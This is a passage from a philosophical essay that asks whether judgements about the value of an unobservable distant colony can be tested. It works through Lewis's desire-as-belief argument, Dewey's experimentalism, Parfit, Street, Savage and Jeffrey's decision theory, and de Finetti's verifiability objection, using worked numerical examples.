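Beliefs and desires each follow a rule when a person learns something. After learning E, her belief in any statement becomes what her belief in it *given E* used to be. Her desire for A is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, shows what follows from the averaging rule: once she has learned E, only the ways that include E are left, so V(A) becomes the old V(A and E). Lewis's simpler argument, from 1996, takes the case in which she learns A itself:

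1. Her desire for A becomes her old desire for "A and A". That is the same as A, so the desire has not changed.
2. Her belief that A would be good becomes C(A°|A), the degree to which she used to believe it given A.
3. The thesis must still hold after she has learned A, so V(A) = C(A°|A).
4. The thesis held before she learned A, so V(A) = C(A°).
5. Therefore C(A°|A) = C(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are probabilistically independent, so learning that something has happened can never make her more or less confident that it is good.

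Even a person who begins with this independence will lose it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, works through what happens when she learns "A or A°". Let A be the statement that someone founds the colony, and A° the statement that founding it would be good. Suppose the donor gives a probability of one quarter to each of four possibilities: the colony is founded and that is good, it is founded and that is not good, it is not founded but would have been good, and it is not founded and would not have been good. Both C(A°) and C(A°|A) are 1/2. A well-informed friend then tells her that at least one of A and A° is true. She rules out the fourth possibility and gives each of the others a probability of one third. C(A°) rises to 2/3, but C(A°|A) stays at 1/2, so the thesis now requires her desire for the colony to be founded to have two different strengths.

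The friend's remark is contrived, but Piller quotes a more natural case from Lewis (1988). Stanley has often escaped the anger of some pirates by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic learns that Stanley is not an orphan. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry, since they will soon find out too, and he also wants them to be angry more than before, since Stanley deserves it. The thesis doesn't allow a single discovery to change both how likely Frederic thinks their anger is and how much he wants it.

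Some invented figures show why. Let *x* be the probability, in Frederic's eyes, that Stanley lied. If Stanley lied, the chance of anger is 0.9 and the anger would be good. If he told the truth, the chance is 0.1 and the anger would not be good. Frederic's belief that anger would be good then has strength *x*. His desire for it, by the averaging rule, is the probability that Stanley lied given that the pirates are angry:

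V(A) = 0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x))

When *x* is 1/2, the belief has strength 0.5 but the desire has strength 0.9, because the anger would be a sign that Stanley had earned it. The two figures agree only when Frederic is certain one way or the other. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's first proof depends on a difference in how belief and desire change. When probabilities shift, belief in A° changes linearly, while desire for A changes as one linear function divided by another. A rational person who tried to keep them equal could not learn in the normal way.

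### Replies to Lewis

In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Price (1989) changes the equation to V(A) = C(A°|A). In an example that Piller quotes, Price imagines that he cares only about money and is the sole heir of Aunt Agatha, who is rich when the economy does well. She would hate to die in a falling market, so she will try to hang on through any recession. Her death would therefore be a sign that there was a fortune to inherit. Price argues that if we can see that learning an outcome had happened would change how we value it, we should use the changed valuation when we deliberate. His equation gives Frederic's desire a strength of 0.9, as the averaging rule does.

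Piller objects that someone who is sure that whatever happens is good would have to assign the highest value both to an event and to its not happening. Price could probably accept that, since such a person has no reason to hope for one outcome over another.

Lewis had a different answer. In Campbell's reconstruction, he claimed that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the statement that something objectively good happens. Two rational people with the same starting assumptions and the same information would then have to want the same things. Lewis called this a form of anti-Humeanism "but not the right form", and he didn't try to refute it. This is a large concession, because it leaves open the view that wanting the colony to flourish is just expecting that, if it flourishes, something good will have happened.

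Campbell argues that the original thesis survives, because its defender must treat C(A°) as a conditional probability, the probability of a good outcome given A, so learning A could not change it. But Campbell admits that Lewis had argued in the 1970s that no statement can have a probability that always matches such a conditional probability. If Lewis was right, no statement can serve as A°.

Lewis assumed that A° is one fixed statement, the same for everybody and before and after any discovery. Hájek and Pettit consider what happens if "A is good" instead means "I approve of A", or something else that depends on the speaker's state of mind. Frederic's attitudes change when he learns about Stanley, so the statement he makes with the words "their anger would be good" may change too. The proofs then no longer apply, because they compare his desire with the statement those words used to express.

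Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. If a person desires A to degree 0.9, we can nearly always find some statement that she believes to degree 0.9, but nothing makes it the statement that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories do give the statement a suitable content. On one version of consequentialism, for instance, the right act for a person is the one that produces the most good by her own estimate of what will follow.

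They also face an old difficulty. If each donor reports her own approval, then one who calls the launch good and one who denies it do not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who think their minds are similar will treat any difference as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, perhaps through lack of information, and so have reason to keep talking. This may work for friends who share most of their values, but it doesn't resolve Stevenson's hard cases, where both sides know the facts and still differ. And if "the launch is good" means that the donor approves of it, she can confirm it by examining her own attitudes, without learning anything about whether the settlers are worth caring about.

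Other critics think Lewis's equation misstated his opponents' view. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person wants a thing in proportion to its *expected goodness*, which Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept. An expectation is an average, and it need not match any belief. The expected score on a fair die is 3.5, though nobody believes the die will show 3.5. Piller adds that the mathematics doesn't depend on what "good" means, so if Lewis's argument worked, it would also prevent a follower of Hume from wanting whatever she believes will best satisfy her own desires.

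Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reach the same conclusion and point out that Smith had allowed for it. A follower of Hume can say that beliefs and desires are separate states and that a rational person will align them. Bradley and Stefánsson also reject the first step of the derivation. In the usual version of the decision theory that Lewis relied on, anything already certain has the same desirability as a tautology, so learning A generally changes how desirable A is. The conflict with Lewis's first step partly reflects a convention about where to put the zero on the scale, and Lewis could reply that he was holding the scale fixed.

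*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) gives the reply that bears most directly on testing. It describes each possible world by all the ordinary facts and all the truths about value. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is correct can consider any set of facts together with any set of values. If the probability she gives each combination is the probability of the facts multiplied by the probability of the values, learning a fact will never change her beliefs about value. The independence that Lewis thought fragile will then last, provided that she learns only facts and that A° is purely about value.

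Frederic's case doesn't meet this condition, because whether the anger would be good depends partly on whether Stanley lied. Bradley and List therefore prefer to apply the thesis only to complete descriptions of the facts. Frederic would rate each complete description of Stanley and the pirates, then average those ratings to work out how much he wants the pirates to be angry.

If a person thinks that facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason why her desire for A should stay the same when she learns A. They imagine an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres. She would like athletic merit to depend mostly on jumping. If she learned that she would run a fast 100 metres, she might like merit to depend on sprinting instead.

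Their construction saves the idea that desires match beliefs about value, but it offers little to anyone who hoped that experience could test those beliefs. Nothing the donor learned about the settlers, whether at home or by somehow visiting the colony, would make her more or less confident about what is good. Someone who thinks that facts can be evidence about value has to accept that the two are correlated, and therefore that learning something has happened may change how much she wants it.

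## The view that values are claims, tested by experience or known without it

John Dewey thought that facts are evidence about value, and that people collect this evidence whenever they act on what they value and see how it turns out. Other philosophers agree with him that value judgements can be true or false, which emotivists deny, but they don't think experience shows which are true. They think people know that agony is bad by thinking about it, much as they know that there is no largest prime number.

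### Dewey's experiments

Dewey (1939), in *Theory of valuation*, thought value statements were more like hypotheses than like the commands and wishes Carnap compared them to. The work appeared in the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science*, a series that Carnap helped to edit.

Dewey separates liking something from judging that it is worth liking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream shows that she likes it but makes no judgment. An adult who keeps getting stomach aches after eating ice cream has to decide whether to give it up, take pills, or buy the lactose-free kind. If she decides that the lactose-free kind is best, she is predicting that she will be content with all the results, including how she feels an hour later. She can test that prediction by eating some.

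Dewey had made a similar point in *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), by distinguishing "satisfying" from "satisfactory". Someone who calls a coat satisfying reports that it has pleased him, but if he calls it satisfactory, he claims that it "will do", which "involves a prediction" about how it will serve him.

Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that for Dewey a value judgement is about whether a course of action is adequate to perform some function. Experience can confirm that without any special kind of moral fact.

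The standard objection to Dewey is that he tests only means. The lactose-free ice cream is better because the woman wants to avoid stomach ache, but she has not tested whether stomach ache is bad. Dewey replies that people also revise their ends when they find out what those ends involve. Suppose someone walking to a lake finds that she would have to cross a deep ditch on a narrow log, with poor balance and a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides that she doesn't want to go to the lake so much. The donor might likewise lose interest in the colony once she learned what the voyage would do to the crew.

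But the walker gives up the lake because she fears injury, and Dewey admits that deliberation always stops at something a person simply holds dear. He answers that she can examine that value on another occasion, so on his view a person can test any value, but never all of them at once.

Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation*, asks how the liking that precedes an inquiry is related to the value that results from it. If they differ in kind, Dewey has to explain what connects them. If they differ only in emphasis, as he eventually decided in a footnote, then perhaps all value is just what somebody feels. This matters for testing because the woman's experiment also ends in a feeling, her liking for the result. If that liking is no better than the one she started with, it is hard to see what it confirms. Dewey's best reply is probably that the second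 liking is better informed. A connoisseur and a novice may enjoy the same wine, but the connoisseur knows what she likes about it and has enough experience to expect that she will keep liking it.

### C. I. Lewis on success and failure

C. I. Lewis, a Harvard logician (not the David Lewis who attacked the desire-as-belief thesis), also thought of valuation as a kind of empirical knowledge. His main work on the subject is *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, he distinguished three sorts of value statement:

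- An *expressive* statement voices a value that someone is experiencing now, as in "This is delicious." It makes no claim that a test could upset.
- A *terminating* evaluation predicts that an action will lead to a certain valuable experience. If I say that I will enjoy the soup, one spoonful settles the matter.
- A *non-terminating* evaluation claims that an object or a state of affairs is good. "This is a good violin" implies any number of predictions about different players, halls and years, and no series of concerts could exhaust them.

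Like most of the value judgements people care about, "The colony is good" is non-terminating. C. I. Lewis held that the success of an act may never be fully verified, because its results go on affecting things. He also thought that nobody can verify that her life is good on the whole, because she never has the whole of it in front of her at once. If people may still try to live well, the lack of complete verification is not enough to rule out the colony. However, the donor gets no results at all about the settlers, whereas the violinist and the person living her life get partial results all the time.

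In C. I. Lewis's theory, only experience is good for its own sake, and everything else is good because of the experiences it leads to. This resembles the view that only preferences about experience make sense, but it doesn't limit whose experience counts, so the colony has value if the settlers enjoy their lives. A promise kept to a dead man has value only if keeping it makes some difference to the living.

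C. I. Lewis thought the emotivists had to be wrong, because an act succeeds only if its result has the value the agent ascribed to it. If no value judgement were true, no act could succeed. An emotivist would presumably answer that an act succeeds when the agent gets what she wants and still wants it once she has it. Lewis is more persuasive about failure. An act can fail because the intended result doesn't come about, or because it does and turns out not to be worth having. The donor's project could fail in either way without her ever knowing.

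### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) replaces the experiment with an imaginary adviser. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The adviser, Lonnie-Plus, is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body and circumstances and no faults of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton holds that this is what makes clear fluids good for Lonnie. Railton asks what the adviser would want *for Lonnie* because their needs differ, since Lonnie might need a doctor's opinion that Lonnie-Plus would have no use for.

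Facts about dehydration determine what Lonnie-Plus would want, and they also affect how Lonnie feels. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids, he will feel better, and he may begin to want them without knowing why. Railton thinks such feedback often moves people towards their own good, though not reliably. He makes a similar claim about societies. If the rules neglect a group's interests, its members are likely to become discontented, and their discontent creates pressure to change the rules.

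Theories of this type come closest to Dewey's own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but he would have objected that they improve a person's knowledge without improving his character. A cruel man who learned every fact might just become better at cruelty. Dewey would ask whether we could approve of someone who wanted to be cruel. He also denied that information could ever be complete, because circumstances keep changing and people keep thinking of new ways to live.

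Complete information would include how the settlers are doing, since an imaginary adviser doesn't have to wait for a signal. If the settlers are miserable, the fully informed donor would presumably want her real self not to want the launch. On Railton's account, the judgement can therefore be true or false even though no one at home can check it. But Railton is defining a person's own good, and the donor may not think the launch is good *for her* at all. In that case, she should ask what the settlers' own informed selves would want for them.

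### Reward as evidence

A more recent proposal on LessWrong adds psychology to Dewey's idea. People often say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but that was just what everyone expected." Someone who says this seems to be correcting a belief about her own values. According to the proposal, people estimate what they value and revise that estimate in response to *reward*, the pleasant or unpleasant signal that follows an experience or a thought.

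Suppose a diner tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, so she raises her estimate of their value. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae, and the mental image makes her lower her estimate. When she hears that they are very healthy, she raises it again without any new feeling, because she already values health. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so her disgust is weak evidence of what she values, and she partly discounts it.

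Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. If it rains on 30 per cent of nights and a sprinkler on a random timer runs on half of all nights, a wet path in the morning raises the probability of rain to 0.3/0.65, or about 46 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler is enough to account for the wet path.

One critic objects that values simply change. A diner who tries larvae and likes them has learned how they taste, but the critic thinks it makes no sense to ask whether she liked them all along. Similarly, a teenager who abandons his highest ideal as he grows up has changed his values, not discovered that he was mistaken about them. A defender suggests that the diner's expected utility changed as she learned about the food, while her underlying utility function stayed the same. The critic asks what this fixed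 function was before she was born, and sees no reason to believe in it.

The proposal is only that human beings reason *as though* they had values to discover. On this view, values are like an apple in a computer-generated film. There is no apple behind the screen, but a viewer can still find out where its spots are, and if half the picture suddenly goes blue, she will blame the television rather than the apple. The apple may also slowly turn into a different apple, so the proposal allows for values that change.

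Another critic asks how anyone could tell whether an unexpected feeling is misleading or shows that their values differ from what they thought. If a woman who loves singing gets nothing from it while she is ill, she can say that the illness has disturbed her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well. No further feeling will decide between these explanations. The reply is that scientists accept similar uncertainty about ordinary quantities. On the standard statistical model, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle in a gas would remain slightly unsure of its temperature. But that uncertainty is negligible because there are so many particles. Uncertainty about values can be much greater, since two people could have much the same feelings all their lives and still disagree completely about whether a pleasant illusion would be good enough for them.

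### What would test the value of the colony?

Dewey tests a value judgement by acting on it and seeing whether people value the consequences. After the launch, the consequences at home are a large bill, speeches and perhaps a generation proud of itself. These would be the same even if the colony failed in its second year.

People could still run a related test by founding a similar settlement near enough to report back, and asking the settlers every few years whether they were glad to have gone. This would follow Dewey's advice to apply what people learn from past trials to similar new cases. If the nearby settlers were wretched, the donor should reconsider the distant settlement. But if the nearby colony flourished, the news would reach home and please somebody, so the trial couldn't separate the value of the flourishing from the value of hearing about it.

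The distant settlers can also run the test, since they will soon find out whether their way of life works. Dewey wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, and McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, quotes his description of the good as what "promotes, furthers, assists, a course of activity". The settlers' farming and singing can go well or badly without anyone at home hearing of it, so there will be evidence about whether life in the colony is good, though the donor won't have it.

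A third test concerns the donor's character. Dewey thought we are right to condemn a man who laughs at the victims of an earthquake, even if his laughter hurts nobody, because people who enjoy suffering tend to become cruel. We could likewise study the character of people who care about strangers they will never hear from. They may well keep their promises when nobody is watching, which would be a reason to encourage such concern in general. A sceptic could accept this and still think the concern is wasted on the settlers, because a habit that is useful in general can be useless in a particular case.

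Under the reward proposal, the donor can learn about her values by imagining scenes, just as the diner felt disgust at an imagined scene without taking another bite. She can picture the settlers thriving, then starving while forged messages bring good news home. If the second picture dismays her, she has some evidence that she wants more than good news. But this is evidence about what she values, and she may still wonder whether she is right to value it.

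Suppose one donor wants the settlers to flourish, and another wants only to go on believing that they do. Every test anyone can run at home may leave both donors satisfied. Dewey can say that the first donor's wish concerns more people's lives, and I think he would have counted that in its favour, but he did not learn from any experiment that more people's lives should count.

### Harman and Sturgeon on the burning cat

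If goodness consists in satisfaction or informed wanting, it can easily explain what people observe. Anyone who thinks wrongness is something beyond facts of this kind still has to answer Harman's point that the wrongness of burning the cat does not help explain why the passer-by condemns it.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people explain things by moral facts all the time. One of his examples comes from the historian Bernard DeVoto. A naval officer named Woodworth took charge of a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47, and did it very badly. DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was "just no damned good". If DeVoto was right, Woodworth's bad character explains his conduct, and his conduct explains DeVoto's opinion. That opinion is then evidence of Woodworth's bad character.

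Sturgeon also suggests asking whether the passer-by would have made her judgement if the act had not been wrong. Two acts can't differ only in that one of them is wrong, so if this act had not been wrong, it would have been different in some other way too. Perhaps the children would have been stroking the cat, and she would not have judged it wrong. So the wrongness seems to affect what she thinks.

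Harman would rather suppose that the fire and the pain are the same but the act isn't wrong, in which case the passer-by still makes the same judgment. Sturgeon answers that physics does no better on this test. If the vapour trail and the physicist's training are the same but there is no proton, the physicist still thinks, "There goes a proton." Both observers rely on background theory, and Sturgeon sees no reason to allow this only for the physicist.

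In a reply published in 1986, Harman argued that Sturgeon's question is too weak a test. Someone who thought that wrongness was a by-product with no effects of its own would give the same answer. Similarly, if no train's shadow had moved along the platform on a sunny day, nobody would have boarded the train, but the shadow didn't cause anyone to board. The physicist can also bend the track with a magnet to check that a proton made it and not an electron. It is hard to think of a similar test that the passer-by could use to separate the wrongness of the act from the pain of the cat.

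Even if Sturgeon is right, his view helps the donor only indirectly, because the settlers' flourishing will never cause anyone at home to believe anything. The donor could learn from cases near home that happiness is good and then apply this to the colony, much as she applies the laws of physics to the ship.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), is willing to grant that moral facts explain no observations. He asks why explanation should be the only reason to believe in something. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations need them. But what entitles anyone to trust a good explanation? Enoch's answer is that trying to understand the world is not a hobby that we could drop, so we are justified in believing in whatever the attempt cannot do without. He then argues for truths about what we have reason to do:

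1. Deliberating about what to do is also something that we cannot give up.
2. A person who deliberates is trying to find the choice that makes most sense, and she can't sincerely do that while believing that no choice makes more sense than any other.
3. If we cannot give up an activity, and it cannot do without certain truths, we are justified in believing in those truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are truths about what we have reason to do.

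Deliberating differs from merely picking. A shopper facing a row of identical cereal packets takes one, and would be silly to worry about whether it was the right one. The donor considering whether to spend her savings on the launch does worry, because it seems to her that she could get it wrong.

Enoch disagrees with followers of Hume who say that someone deciding what to do need only ask what she wants most. He thinks this misdescribes her deliberation. If she consults her desires, she is treating them as a reason to act, and she may be unsure whether they are a good one.

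A more troubling objection is that needing a belief doesn't make it true. A man adrift in a lifeboat may need to believe that rescue is coming in order to keep rowing. Enoch replies that explanation is open to the same suspicion, since nothing guarantees that good explanations are true. That is a fair reply, but theories about electrons have led to predictions that could have failed and didn't, and the belief that there are reasons has no comparable record. Enoch can answer that anyone impressed by successful predictions is already trusting explanations. Even so, those predictions make the case for electrons more reassuring than the case for reasons.

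If the argument works, there is a truth about whether the donor should pay for the launch, but she can't learn from the argument what it is.

### Parfit's comparison with mathematics

Derek Parfit thought that she could find out by reflection. In *On What Matters* (2011) he compares truths about reasons with truths about numbers. Neither sort has a location or any effects, and we can't discover either with instruments. If an act would cause someone agony, that counts against it, and Parfit thinks anyone who understands this can see that it is true. To answer the worry about how we could know such things, he points to computers, which reliably give correct answers in arithmetic even though numbers have no effect on them.

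The comparison with mathematics is imperfect. Harman noted in 1977 that mathematics gets some support from experience because physicists use it to explain their observations, and he thought they never need moral principles in the same way. Mathematicians can also usually settle their disagreements with a proof. Parfit, who took disagreement about values very seriously, believed that people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well would end up with nearly the same normative beliefs. He admitted that if they wouldn't, we would have strong grounds for doubting that there are any normative truths. His view is therefore open to a kind of evidence, though nobody can put people in those ideal conditions to collect it.

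### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), asks how people could have come to know truths of this kind. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks there is reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. If we had evolved to live like lions or bees, we would probably think otherwise. Street argues against the view that truths about value do not depend on what people value. Anyone who holds this view has to describe how those truths are related to natural selection.

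If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values are unrelated to the truth about what is valuable, our values could be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat.

The alternative is that selection favoured our ancestors because their value judgements were true. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they ought to look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works equally well whether or not they really ought to have looked after them. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them.

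Enoch tries to show that our value judgements could be largely true without much luck. He assumes that survival is usually good. Selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so many of their value judgements will be true, even though selection never favoured them for being true. Street objects that this uses a value judgement to defend value judgements. Enoch can reply that nobody can check whether eyesight is reliable without using some of their senses. But we also know why accurate eyesight would have helped our ancestors, since those who misjudged the edge of a cliff were more likely to die before having children.

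Katia Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) that Street needs some idea of what the truth about value is to show that evolution has probably led us astray. If we set aside everything we believe about value, we have no such idea, and so no reason to think that evolution has led us astray. Street might settle for the weaker conclusion that we have no reason to think our beliefs about value are true.

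In a 2012 paper, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection favours concern for relatives and for people who may return a favour, but does little to explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. They think this belief comes from reason and so escapes the dilemma. The colony's settlers can never repay anybody, so caring about them looks like a good example of concern that comes from reason. But it may only be an extension of the concern people evolved to feel for their neighbours, and a generous donor can still earn admiration at home. She must also believe that happiness is good, and selection very probably influenced that belief.

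### Acting on a value that no one can test

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. I. Lewis holds that an act succeeds if it achieves its purpose, but is justified if the agent has good grounds for expecting that it will. The donor can therefore be justified in paying for the launch even though nobody at home will ever verify that it succeeded. Dewey would let her treat "this colony is worth founding" as a hypothesis, and would expect her to revise it if the voyage required something terrible, or if settlers on nearer worlds wished they had stayed at home. He would not let her dismiss such evidence by saying that there can be no evidence about this colony.

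On Parfit and Enoch's view, news from nearer worlds is relevant to whether the settlers will be happy, but not to whether their happiness matters. She can be sure that it matters without waiting for any result. Meeting someone who has thought about it just as carefully and disagrees should worry her, because one of them is mistaken and neither can point to an observation that would show which.

Suppose a man insists that the number of pebbles in a distant galaxy matters for its own sake. C. I. Lewis can reject the claim if the pebbles will never improve anyone's experience. Parfit can only ask the man to reconsider whether a number of pebbles could be a reason for anything, and has no further test if the man doesn't change his mind. But a promise to the dead is harder for C. I. Lewis to account for than for Parfit, who can say there is a reason to keep it even if nobody's experience depends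 on it.

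## The view that a preference need only be coherent

A decision theorist would ask whether the man's preferences are consistent with one another, without trying to talk him out of caring about the pebbles. If they were consistent, she would help him work out how to get what he wants.

"Fit together" here means "satisfy certain axioms". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known set in the 1940s:

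- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

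If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function represents them, and she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. People disagree about whether a rational person has to obey every one. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a colony is better or worse than a new hospital, and it isn't obvious that she should be able to.

None of the axioms mentions observation, but they still restrict preferences about things no one can observe. Suppose the person with circular preferences among a large colony, a small one and none can pay a clerk a dollar per change to alter the ship's sealed orders about what to found. The orders are initially for a large colony. She pays to change them to none, then to small, then back to large. She can tell that she has spent three dollars and ended up with the same orders, even though she will never see any colony.

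### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known odds, but the odds for a colony are unknown. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences. He divided a decision into *states*, which the person can't influence; *consequences*, which she cares about; and *acts*, which determine the consequence she gets in each state.

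| | If a colony would flourish | If a colony would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The settlers flourish, and the money is gone | The colony dies out, and the money is gone |
| Stay home | No settlers, and she keeps the money | No settlers, and she keeps the money |

Savage gives the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before an election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. Savage concludes that he should buy it without knowing who will win. This advice would be just as good if the businessman were never to learn the result.

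Savage's theory requires people to rank some strange acts. For every consequence, the acts must include one that produces it in every state. The donor must therefore rank an act that makes the settlers flourish even if their ship would have broken up on the way.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied. A person in Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions. "I pay for the launch" is one and "the settlers flourish" is another, and she can rank both although she can bring about only the first. The desirability of a proposition is the average that appeared in Lewis's argument about desire and belief:

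V(launch) = P(flourish | launch) × V(launch and flourish) + P(fail | launch) × V(launch and fail)

Jeffrey suggested thinking of a proposition's desirability as how welcome the news that it is true would be. The donor will never receive news from the colony, but she can still ask how welcome it would be. She can also rank "they flourish and I never hear of it" above "they fail and I hear that they flourish", since these are different propositions. Someone who wanted only the pleasure of good news would rank them the other way round.

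Decision theorists take it for granted that the propositions mean something, so their axioms can't answer someone who thinks "the colony flourishes" is meaningless.

### The launch in numbers

Suppose the donor gives a flourishing colony a value of 100, and the launch costs her 10. Success then has a net value of 90, failure has a net value of −10, and staying home has a value of 0. She thinks the chance of success is 0.7. The launch is worth

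0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (−10) = 63 − 3 = 60

to her, so she should pay for it. At any other probability *p*, the launch is worth 100*p* − 10, so she should still pay if she thinks the chance of success is anything above 0.1.

These figures are right only if a failed colony is no worse than no colony, apart from the wasted money. If the settlers might starve slowly, she should give failure a lower value. With the same probabilities, the launch is no longer worthwhile if that value is below −210.

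Her brother has experience-only preferences. He agrees with her about the engines, the crew and the 0.7, but he will have the same experiences whether the colony flourishes or fails. All he sees is the cost, so the launch is worth −10 to him and he stays home. (He might pay if he expected to enjoy watching the ship leave by more than 10.)

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who gives up some of her own good to reduce other people's pain. A critic who calls her irrational is objecting to her goals, and she may still be combining those goals with her beliefs coherently. If we defined utility as her own pleasure or welfare, we would be treating an objection to what she wants as an objection to how she reasons.

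So the axioms permit the donor's preference without requiring her brother to share it. But they do constrain her other choices. If a spare pump would raise the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.75, it is worth 5 to her. If she refuses to pay 1 for it, she has to revise her view of how much the pump would help, how much the settlers' success matters to her, or how much the money does.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

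No one will ever be able to check whether 0.7 was a good estimate, but the donor can build it from parts that people have tested. Suppose engineers have sent fourteen similar ships on long flights within reach of home, and thirteen arrived. Of eight colonies on nearby worlds, seven flourished. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *s* successes in *n* trials, the next trial has a probability of success of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if every long-run rate of success seemed equally likely beforehand. The rule gives 14/16 for arriving and 8/10 for flourishing after arrival, and the product is 0.7.

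The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, explained that this sort of reasoning requires a person to regard the trials as *exchangeable*. This means that she gives the same probability to any given number of successes, whatever order they come in. She can then learn about the next case from earlier ones. De Finetti thought that exchangeability was a judgement made by the person estimating the probability rather than a fact about the ships.

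She may doubt that the distant colony belongs in the same series as the nearby ones. The laws of physics are the same there, but the voyage is longer and nobody can send help. If she lowers the chance of arrival to 0.6 and the chance of flourishing to 0.5, the probability of success falls to 0.3, but the launch is still worth 20.

De Finetti called probabilities subjective, but he didn't think people could pick any number they liked. Berkovitz reports in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that he told them to consider every aspect of the problem, compare it with similar situations and look for the reasons behind other people's estimates. People who start with different opinions often come to agree as evidence accumulates. Two donors could come to agree this way about nearby colonies, but if they disagree about how closely the distant colony resembles the nearby ones,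 no report from it will ever resolve their disagreement.

### De Finetti's objection

De Finetti's methods are useful to the donor, but he would probably not have called the result a probability. On Berkovitz's reading, he thought only verifiable events have probabilities. Berkovitz says almost every other interpreter has overlooked this.

The reason is that de Finetti tested degrees of belief with bets. For a bet that pays a stake of one dollar if a statement is true, a person's *betting quotient* is the fraction of the stake that she considers a fair price, whether she is buying or selling the bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if someone's quotients break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those quotients, called a *Dutch Book*, that guarantees a loss to one side.

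Suppose a woman considers 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains in Leeds tomorrow, and 30 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker buys both bets from her for 80 cents. One of them will win, so she will have to pay him a dollar and will lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

If the bets are instead about the colony, the bookmaker pays her 80 cents and she keeps it, because neither bet is ever settled. No quotients about the colony can lead to a loss, so the test can't separate coherent quotients from incoherent ones.

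De Finetti later preferred a test without a bookmaker, because a bookmaker might know more than the person betting with him. The person states a number *d* for each event and receives a penalty in proportion to (1 − *d*)² if the event happens and *d*² if it doesn't. If she states 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, her penalties add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. If she had stated 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. But Berkovitz argues that for de Finetti the penalty applies only to events that someone can verify, so on this reading she receives no penalty for anything she says about the colony.

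De Finetti may not have meant to exclude the colony. He called the notion of verifiability "often vague and illusive", and according to Berkovitz he allowed highly theoretical or idealised kinds of verification. The settlers themselves can verify whether they are flourishing. Perhaps that would have been enough for him, although the donor still couldn't collect on a bet.

A more basic reply is that the donor has a use for her estimate. Berkovitz explains de Finetti's restriction by saying that expectations about unverifiable events have no instrumental value, meaning that they don't help in managing uncertainty. That is true for someone who only wants to avoid losing money. But the donor wants the settlers to do well, and her bad reasoning can make them worse off even if she never learns of it.

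Suppose there is room on the ship for two small crates. The first holds farm tools, which will do the settlers one unit of good if their crops grow and none if the crops fail. The second holds dried food, which will do one unit of good if the crops fail and none if they grow. Together the crates are certain to do one unit of good. If the donor gives the crops a 0.5 chance of growing and a 0.3 chance of failing, and adds up the expected values of the crates, she gets 0.8. She would then replace them with a crate of blankets that is certain to do 0.9 units of good. The settlers would lose a tenth of a unit whether the crops grow or fail. This is a Dutch Book in which the loss falls on the settlers, whether or not anyone at home finds out.

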